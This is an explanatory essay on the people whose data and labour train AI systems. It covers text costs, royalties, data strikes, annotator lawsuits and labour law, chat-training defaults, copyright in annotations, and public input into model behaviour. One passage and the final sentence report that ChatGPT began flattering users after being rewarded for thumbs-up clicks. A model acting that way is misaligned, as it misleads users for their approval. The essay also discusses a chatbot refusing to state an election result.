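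For every model, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Several recent datasets would cost more than $10 billion each. For eight of ten companies, one dataset would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would cost more than a full year's revenue.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately set a low price per word. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition. But the total could still be high, because it includes payment for spam, duplicates and other text that a developer would never commission. Some of the writers, such as journalists, have also already earned a wage for the same words.

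Text is nonrival, and many developers train on overlapping copies of the web, but the estimate counts the full cost of writing it for each one. If all 64 models had used the same text and split the cost equally, GPT-4's ratio of text cost to training cost would fall from 300 to about 5. For models with a ratio of 10, the text would cost much less than the training.

The estimate is good evidence that pretraining uses an enormous amount of human effort. Whether developers owe anyone for it is a separate question. Kandpal and Raffel think they do, but also give an opposing example, in which a software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, uses it to speed up her company's product and gets a raise. Few people would say she owes the blogger a share. A developer might say its model has learned from the web in the same way. One difference is that the model, unlike the engineer,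 can then write blog posts for millions of readers at almost no cost, which is the kind of competition writers object to.

A compulsory payment could also drive out small developers, since only the richest companies could afford it. Kandpal and Raffel therefore suggest looking at royalties, a share of revenue that contributors receive over time.

### About $4 a year

OpenAI's revenue per user gives a rough idea of how much a royalty could pay. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI paid out all its revenue, leaving nothing for computers or staff, the average user would get about $42 a year. A tenth of revenue would give each user about $4 a year, which an American data worker on $15 an hour earns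 in about 17 minutes.

Users still have a claim worth discussing, even if the average payment would be small. Most users do very little, and a small payment may be right for a few clicks. Users also differ greatly in how much they contribute, which the average doesn't show. If 1% of them supplied nearly all the useful feedback, a tenth of revenue would come to more than $400 for each of them. A union that collected the whole $5 billion could also spend it on something its members share.

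The arithmetic doesn't support a claim to payment either. I picked a tenth because it is a round number, and the calculation doesn't measure how much users' reactions improve the model. Annotators and the people who wrote the pretraining text could claim part of the same money. Revenue per user limits what OpenAI could pay out of its current sales. Whether it owes users anything depends on whether they are working and whether the free service already compensates them.

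### How many people does a data strike need?

Dina gains nothing by threatening to withdraw her photographs, but if Emil joins her, the company could lose $90 a month. The *data strike* is based on the same reasoning. Users try to force a company to change by withholding or deleting the data it needs for its models.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, tested the idea in simulations. They deleted the strikers' ratings from a dataset, retrained the recommendation system and measured how much worse it got. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reports that about 30% of Netflix's users, then about 55 million people, would have to take part. The same share of OpenAI's weekly users would be 360 million people.

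In the earlier example of averaging ratings, the error rises by 0.5% if 1% of users leave at random and by about 20% if 30% do, with no sudden jump at 30%. Real recommendation systems are more complicated, but the number of strikers needed still depends on how much damage would make a company negotiate, which a simulation can't show.

A strike's effect also depends on who takes part. Farah could halve the app's revenue by striking alone. People with rare knowledge, such as the few doctors who correct a chatbot in a particular language, may have more bargaining power than millions of people whose data resembles everyone else's.

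If a company keeps a model that has already learned from the strikers' data, a strike can only stop the model from improving. That would matter more to Cursor, which retrains on users' reactions every few hours, than to a company that updates its model once a year. *Data Leverage* notes that a strike's success depends on how well regulations can force companies to delete their models or retrain them regularly.

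Strikes also hurt the strikers, who lose the service or get worse recommendations, while people who don't join share any benefits. *Data Leverage* is fairly optimistic that strikes could spread without central leadership, as hashtag campaigns do. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose a union that would control the platform's access to its members' data, so that it could cut the flow from all of them at once. They add that on a social network, friends would put pressure on anyone who broke the strike. The union would need tens of millions of members before it could strike this way, and nobody has built one.

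Users can also give their data to a company's competitor, which Vincent and Hecht call *conscious data contribution* in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* Because data is nonrival, they can do this without leaving the original service. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies groups who influence a music recommender by making small changes to their own playlists, which remain pleasant to listen to. Such a group may need fewer people than a strike does, because it only has to change some of the recommendations, whereas strikers have to make the whole system worse.

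Vincent, Prewitt and Li want trusted organisations to negotiate with AI companies on behalf of large groups. These organisations could bargain over money, what a company may use the data for and what it has to report. Competition law is an obstacle, because independent sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore ask competition authorities to state which joint ventures are legal and to make exceptions where necessary. Their plan is mainly for professionals such as journalists and researchers, who already have associations and know what they produce. It would also cover records of people's chatbot use, but those people would have to build their organisations from scratch.

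### Associations and lawsuits

Paid annotators are easier to organise than users, since they know they are working and can find one another. Kenya's Data Labelers Association brings together people who otherwise work alone. But it has little control over the supply of labour, because companies can send simple tasks to another country or give them to a model.

Some annotators have gone to court, including those suing Scale AI over disturbing material. In May 2025, annotators in a proposed class action in California accused Surge AI of wrongly treating them as independent contractors and not paying them for training. Deciding which company to sue can be hard when an AI developer hires through a chain of other firms. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed content moderators who had reviewed posts for Meta through an outsourcing company to sue Meta itself.

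Cases about delivery riders show how much can depend on a worker's legal status. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the app Glovo were employees, and that the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to fire drivers. But lawsuits are slow, and a worker who earns a few cents per task can't easily pay for one.

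### Europe's directive

Simet and Bacciarelli would prefer rules that protect everyone from the start. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, tries to set such rules. It applies to companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The work itself can be online. The definition would probably include a data vendor that tracks its contractors' computers.

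If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Freelancers get some protection too. A platform must tell them how it monitors them, and its software may not process data about their emotional state or collect data about them when they aren't working. Only a human may decide to close a worker's account. If an automated system contributes to a decision to refuse payment, the platform must give written reasons. People who work through an intermediary must get the same level of protection, which is important in data labelling because the business has so many layers.

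The directive applies wherever the platform is based, but only to work done in the EU. It therefore protects an annotator in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi, even if they label the same pictures for the same vendor.

For now the directive doesn't do much for most annotators in Europe either, because it works by telling governments to pass laws, and they had until 2 December 2026 to do so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Unions also fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries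 that are late, but the €34 million it fined Germany in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers is a small sum for a government of that size.

### A treaty that includes data labelling

A worldwide agreement could also cover the annotator in Nairobi. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, while Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers* reports 38 abstentions. The United States, where most of the large vendors are based, voted against the treaty.

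The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to protect workers' right to organise and bargain collectively, whether or not they are employees. Human Rights Watch names data labelling and content moderation among the kinds of work it covers. The right to bargain could help an association of freelancers such as the one in Kenya. Workers must also get clear information about their pay, and can ask for a review if a platform closes their account or withholds money. They may leave a task that they reasonably believe puts their health in imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences. Annotators who see disturbing pictures might be able to use that right, although it may be hard to prove that harm is "imminent" when it builds up over months.

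The rule on minimum wages is weaker. It applies only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to freelancers. Most annotators are formally classified as freelancers. A country can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it finds special problems of a substantial nature. RIPESS (2026), a solidarity economy network, regrets that negotiators ran out of time to finish a second text with detailed guidance.

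The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force twelve months after the second ratification. Even if two countries had ratified it on the day of the vote, it could not have applied before June 2027. Once it is in force, an annotator's protection will depend mostly on the country where she works. If Kenya ratifies and the United States doesn't, Kenya will have to enforce the rules against American companies that operate there.

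### What about people who aren't paid?

The directive covers work "in return for payment", and the treaty covers work "for remuneration or payment". A Mechanical Turk worker in Lisbon might draw a box around a bus for two cents, while someone else there draws the same box in an hCaptcha puzzle to get into a website. hCaptcha may sell the second box to an AI developer, but neither law treats the person who drew it as a worker.

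| | Annotator in Lisbon | Annotator in Nairobi | Unpaid user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over pay or employment status | Possible | Possible, if a court accepts that it can hear the case | Unlikely to succeed; the Gmail user's consumer claim failed |
| EU directive | Yes, once Portugal has passed a law | No | No |
| ILO treaty | If Portugal ratifies | If Kenya ratifies | No |
| Data strike or collective bargaining over data | Possible | Possible | Possible, but only simulated so far |

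This limit makes sense because a minimum wage for thumbs-up clicks would be hard to administer, and most people who like a post don't want to become employees. But it also lets a company avoid the rules on platform work by collecting the same labels from people it doesn't pay.

Unpaid users have to rely on data protection law instead. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues put some hope in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people find out what a company holds about them, withdraw their data and move it to a competitor. Those rights would make it easier to go on a data strike or help a rival. But they belong to individuals, so a user who wants to bargain still has to persuade many others to use them at the same time.

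## Who controls a system built from many people's feedback?

A user can limit what a company learns from her by withdrawing her chats from training, but she has no say in what it does with everyone else's chats. There may also be no equally good chatbot to switch to. The question of control therefore includes who may keep and copy the data, who decides what the model should learn from it, and whether rivals can get enough feedback to compete.

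### What happens to a chat

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. To opt out, someone on a personal plan has to switch off "Improve the model for everyone" under data controls in the settings. Opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model*. OpenAI also doesn't use temporary chats to improve its models while they remain temporary.

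Anthropic adopted similar terms in August 2025. Before that, it left consumer chats out of training by default. Google also trained on personal Gemini chats by default in 2025.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the terms | 2026; storage time from 2025 | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Trains on personal chats by default | Yes | Yes; the user sees a choice with the switch already on | Yes |
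| How to refuse | Switch off training, or use a temporary chat | Switch off training | Switch off saved activity, or use a temporary chat |
| How long the company keeps a chat | Until the user deletes it, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years with training on; with it off, usually up to 30 days after deletion | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it |

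Opting out of AI training means giving up more in some services than in others. ChatGPT users can opt out and keep their old chats, but Gemini users who switched off saved activity also lost their chat history.

Defaults matter because many people never open the settings. If nine users in ten leave a switch alone, the company can train on chats from 90% of users when training is on by default and 10% when it is off. OpenAI reverses the default for business customers and doesn't train on their data unless they choose to share it, which organisations can do for each project. Businesses may get the better default because a company with trade secrets and lawyers can easily refuse a contract.

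Opting out doesn't always keep a user's conversations out of training. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, if a user who had opted out rated an answer, the company could train on the whole conversation. A court can also override deletion. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order covered new chats until that September.

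All these settings leave it to each user to protect her own data. Google's new role as a processor for reCAPTCHA instead limits what Google may do with everyone's answers.

### Who owns an annotation?

In September 2026 a US appeals court decided who controls one elaborate kind of annotation. Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes court opinions with headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by its editors. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. ABA Journal reports that Westlaw refused to give ROSS a licence because it was a competitor.

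The court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS got its training data. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. Its writers graded each passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant".

If a headnote states that a landlord may not keep a deposit to pay for ordinary wear, a memo-writer could turn it into the question "May a landlord keep a deposit to pay for ordinary wear?" Westlaw links each headnote to the passage it summarises, and those were most often the passages the writers graded "great". ROSS's software therefore learned from both the wording of a question and its match to an answer, which were the work of Westlaw's editors.

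Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her explanation that each headnote had to make sense by itself and accurately reflect the opinion. Writing one took decisions that showed a minimal "creative spark". ROSS didn't show the headnotes to its customers, but it used them to build a substitute for Westlaw. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best".

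Copyright could protect model answers, rubrics and detailed written corrections, since their writers decide what to include and how to word it. It almost certainly couldn't protect a thumbs-up or a one-word label like "dog", because neither leaves room for such decisions. A large collection of labels might still get some protection for the way its compiler selected and arranged them.

The legal status of the links between headnotes and passages is less clear. The links worked as labels, but the finding of infringement rests on the headnotes' wording. The lower court compared 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and found undeniable copying in 2,243 of them because the questions followed the headnotes rather than the opinions. A rival that copied only the links and wrote its own questions would have had a better defence. The appeals court didn't decide whether Westlaw's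 system for sorting opinions by topic is original, because ROSS never argued that point.

The ruling protects Thomson Reuters rather than the editors, because in the United States an employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs. Contractors often sign away their rights too. If courts extend copyright to more kinds of annotation, the companies that buy rubrics will benefit more than the people who write them.

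Such ownership can also keep competitors out. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw headnotes to train AI legal search competitor is not fair* reports that the lower court counted the potential market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters' favour. A publisher that owns such a market can decline to sell. ROSS closed in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

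In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), Dave Hansen thinks the court got the *merger doctrine* wrong. This doctrine says that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. His objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, and there are few accurate ways to write one sentence about deposits.

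It is unclear how widely the ruling applies. ROSS's software returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and the court stressed that the case wasn't about generative AI. Copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### What does an annotator's choice count for?

Owning a record of someone's choice doesn't settle what to do with it. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

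- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. If the designers disagree with an annotator, they can simply overrule her.
- **Evidence.** Annotators tell the designers something they don't already know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, but they still make the decision.
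- **Authority.** Annotators decide, as a small legislature would. Their choice counts because they represent the public and the company has agreed to be bound by it, even if the company thinks they are wrong.

One of Coyne's examples is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. Suppose a user asks, and the chatbot can either answer that Joe Biden won or decline to discuss it. The company's policy is to decline, but of 1,000 annotators, 650 prefer the first answer and 350 the second.

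| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | What the 650 votes mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the company would | Which answer fits our policy? | 650 people misread the policy, and the chatbot declines |
| Evidence about facts | People who know about elections | Is the first answer true? | Little, since the official result already shows that it is |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Which answer would most people want? | About 65% want the first answer, and the company decides what to do about it |
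| Authority | A random, representative sample | Which answer should the chatbot give? | The chatbot says that Biden won |

Coyne recommends authority here, meaning that the public should have a binding say. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether a widely used chatbot should refuse to say so affects everyone. The company can follow its own taste on the chatbot's tone, since it owns the product and nobody else has much of a claim, but it should look for evidence on the right dose of a medicine.

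The election example also shows two difficulties with authority. If 650 people had voted for an answer saying that Biden lost, the company would have been right to ignore them. Coyne allows for limits on annotators' discretion, but the company would probably set those limits. It is also unclear who should vote. The election concerns Americans most, but people in many countries use the same chatbot and may want a straight answer.

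Another objection is that a company's own contractors can't have authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create agencies and then let them operate independently. But a government usually needs a new law to abolish such an agency, while an AI company can stop hiring annotators whenever it dislikes their answers. Annotators would need a contract or a law to give them this kind of authority.

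Giving annotators authority also spreads responsibility, which isn't always good. Coyne warns that a company might say the public or independent experts chose its chatbot's behaviour when the company had in fact kept control. It could keep control by training annotators on its own examples and dropping those who disagreed. If the chatbot then did harm, the company would seem less responsible than it was.

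When OpenAI's team trained InstructGPT, it wrote openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". It tested applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers, and treated less than 75% agreement as a mark against them. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but it would ruin a vote. Anthropic gave its early annotators more freedom by letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But its researchers also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted the annotators' independent judgement.

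### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell what role a company's annotators have. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the documents that five companies published about six families of models. It scores how fully they answer each of ten questions, from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). The questions include who chose the goals, how the company hired annotators and whether it published the annotators' choices.

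Only three of the model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, came with good information about their annotators, and only in their early versions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the annotators' instructions and reported that 53% of them were in South-East Asia, 17% were in the United States, and three quarters were under 35. For GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found nothing new about who the annotators were. In its documents for Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says it works with several data work platforms and describes the tasks in general terms. Alibaba doesn't say in its Qwen documents who the annotators were or how many choices they made.

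Some claims about annotators are impossible to check. For example, the InstructGPT figures don't fit well with the theory that African annotators taught ChatGPT to write "delve", but OpenAI may have hired different people for later models.

The instructions annotators receive matter as much as their nationality. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. The same annotator could therefore choose a detailed but risky answer in training and a cautious one in testing, without changing her opinion of either answer. The survey found little in later documents about how companies want annotators to settle such conflicts.

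Secrecy is one possible reason for the decline, but Chalkidis suggests others. Companies may have little new to report about human feedback, and they now write more about reasoning and other new abilities. They also train on much more model-generated data, so people's choices may matter less. He studied only published documents, so a company with low grades may still have careful instructions that it hasn't published.

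### Do more users make a better model?

People often argue that feedback favours the market leader. More users give more feedback. That feedback improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If each of these effects is strong, a small rival can never catch up.

The second step has diminishing returns. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the accuracy of reward models rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of comparisons doubled. Suppose one company has 64 million ratings, its rival has one million, and each doubling adds one percentage point of accuracy. The leader is six doublings ahead, so its 63 million extra ratings give it a six-point lead. To gain one more point, the rival needs another one million ratings, while the leader needs another 64 million.

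More feedback can also make a model worse. When OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up clicks, the model began to flatter users. A company with few users can also get some of the feedback it lacks by hiring people or using AI judges. Early preference datasets had only 50,000 to 200,000 pairs, according to Chalkidis, and a developer can produce that many this way.

The argument is stronger for unusual requests. If one chat in a million is about Welsh farm tenancies, a service with a billion chats has 1,000 examples, while one with ten million has ten. That gap could make a real difference. A market leader may therefore have a large advantage on thousands of rare questions but little on common ones.

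It is harder to tell whether users would notice a slightly better model. People also choose a chatbot for its price or because it came with their phone, so a small improvement won't necessarily bring in more users, whose feedback could improve the model further.

### What Cursor gets from its editor

Cursor shows that a company can compete with much larger ones by building on a model it didn't make. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. On an independent index of coding tasks, Composer 2.5 scored 63, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude. Newer models have since come out.

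Moonshot made the Kimi model, but Cursor sees what programmers do with it. When a programmer deletes a line the model suggested, Cursor can train on that reaction, which a rival can't get by downloading Kimi.

But the reactions probably explain only a small part of Composer's success. The article attributes the model to extra pretraining on code, practice in a simulated copy of Cursor's own tools, and 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous version, and doesn't mention users' reactions. When Cursor tested live training on an earlier Composer, programmers kept about 2% more of its edits. Owning the editor also helps because Cursor can fit the model to its tools and decide which model its customers see first.

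Investors clearly value the combination. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or else pay $10 billion for their joint work. That price covers the whole business, so it doesn't show what the feedback alone is worth. Cursor also relied on Moonshot, which it doesn't control, though it was training new models from scratch that would end that reliance.

### Buying the supplier

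A company can also try to gain control over paid feedback. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Other AI developers, including Google and OpenAI, were Scale customers.

A vendor knows a lot about its customers' plans. If a developer orders 10,000 rubrics on tax law, the vendor can guess what the developer's next model will do. Scale said it would stay independent and keep customers' data away from Meta, but Google reportedly began moving its work elsewhere within days, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale.

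Meta's investment in Scale gave it a supplier and some experienced staff, but it didn't cut Meta's rivals off from human feedback. Annotators can work for several vendors, and developers took their orders to Scale's competitors. The deal would have been a greater threat if Scale had employed the only people able to do the work.

### Who gets the public's votes?

Developers don't get equal access to free votes from the public. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a widely followed ranking and are also preference data. A company with a model on the site can see the requests visitors send to that model.

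In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. One reason for the imbalance was that the site showed some companies' models to visitors much more often than others. Another was private testing, in which a company enters several unreleased versions and publishes only the one it likes best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

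Private testing can raise a score by luck. If a developer privately tests 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by 10 points either way, the luckiest version will score about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model with and without data from the site. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, was 23.5% without the data and 49.9% with it. This suggests that a company can use the data to do better on the kinds of request that the site's visitors make, but it doesn't show that the model became better at everything else.

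The organisers disputed several of the study's figures. They pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 requests, so the experiment didn't measure votes by real visitors. They also said every developer may enter models for testing, and the public ranking shows only the score of the version a company releases. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models in the ranking.

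The reply addresses the problem of luck fairly well, since new votes should gradually correct a score that was too high once a model is public. It addresses unequal access to data less well. A large company can afford to build and test 27 versions, while a university group may have one, so an equal right to enter still gives them very unequal amounts of feedback. The volunteers who cast the votes have no say in who benefits from their feedback.

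### Attempts to share control

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write a chatbot's principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, what rules an AI system should follow. People could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and used constitutional AI to train a model on them.

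About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's across all nine social categories, such as age and disability, in a standard test. The two models did about equally well on language and maths tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless.

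So public input needn't make a model worse. The project gave the participants influence, but not much authority in Coyne's sense, because the researchers removed some statements, merged others and decided how much support a principle needed. Anthropic had no obligation to use the result in its products. Chalkidis writes that the main developers haven't yet put such ideas into practice, though he thinks a principle about respect for disability rights that Anthropic added for Claude 3 most likely came from this project.

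Another approach is to make feedback public, so that no single company controls it. In 2023 more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, which published 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 ratings of their quality. Anyone could train a model on this data. But the volunteers weren't a cross-section of the public. Nearly 90% of those who answered a survey were men, and their median age was 26. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited more varied groups, as an earlier section described.

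Open collections also go out of date, because they contain judgements of old models' answers. OpenAssistant stopped collecting in 2023, while a company with a popular chatbot gets new reactions every day. Large companies can use open data too. Anthropic first trained its early reward models on votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people had upvoted useful answers for one another. Publishing feedback helps small developers compete, but contributors still can't control who uses it.

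Developers can also let people choose whose judgements count. Coyne discusses *jury learning*, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that predicts how each annotator would judge a comment. A moderator can choose a jury, for example one that is half women, and the software predicts its verdict. When moderators and other practitioners chose their own juries, about 14% of the decisions changed.

That is a large effect for a setting that requires no new labels. The setting exposes a choice that a single reward model hides, but whoever runs the website gets to make it. The people whose comments the site removes would also need a say in choosing the jury. A personal setting, such as a Midjourney profile, gives the user control, but only over the pictures she gets. To stop ChatGPT from flattering other users, she still has to persuade OpenAI.
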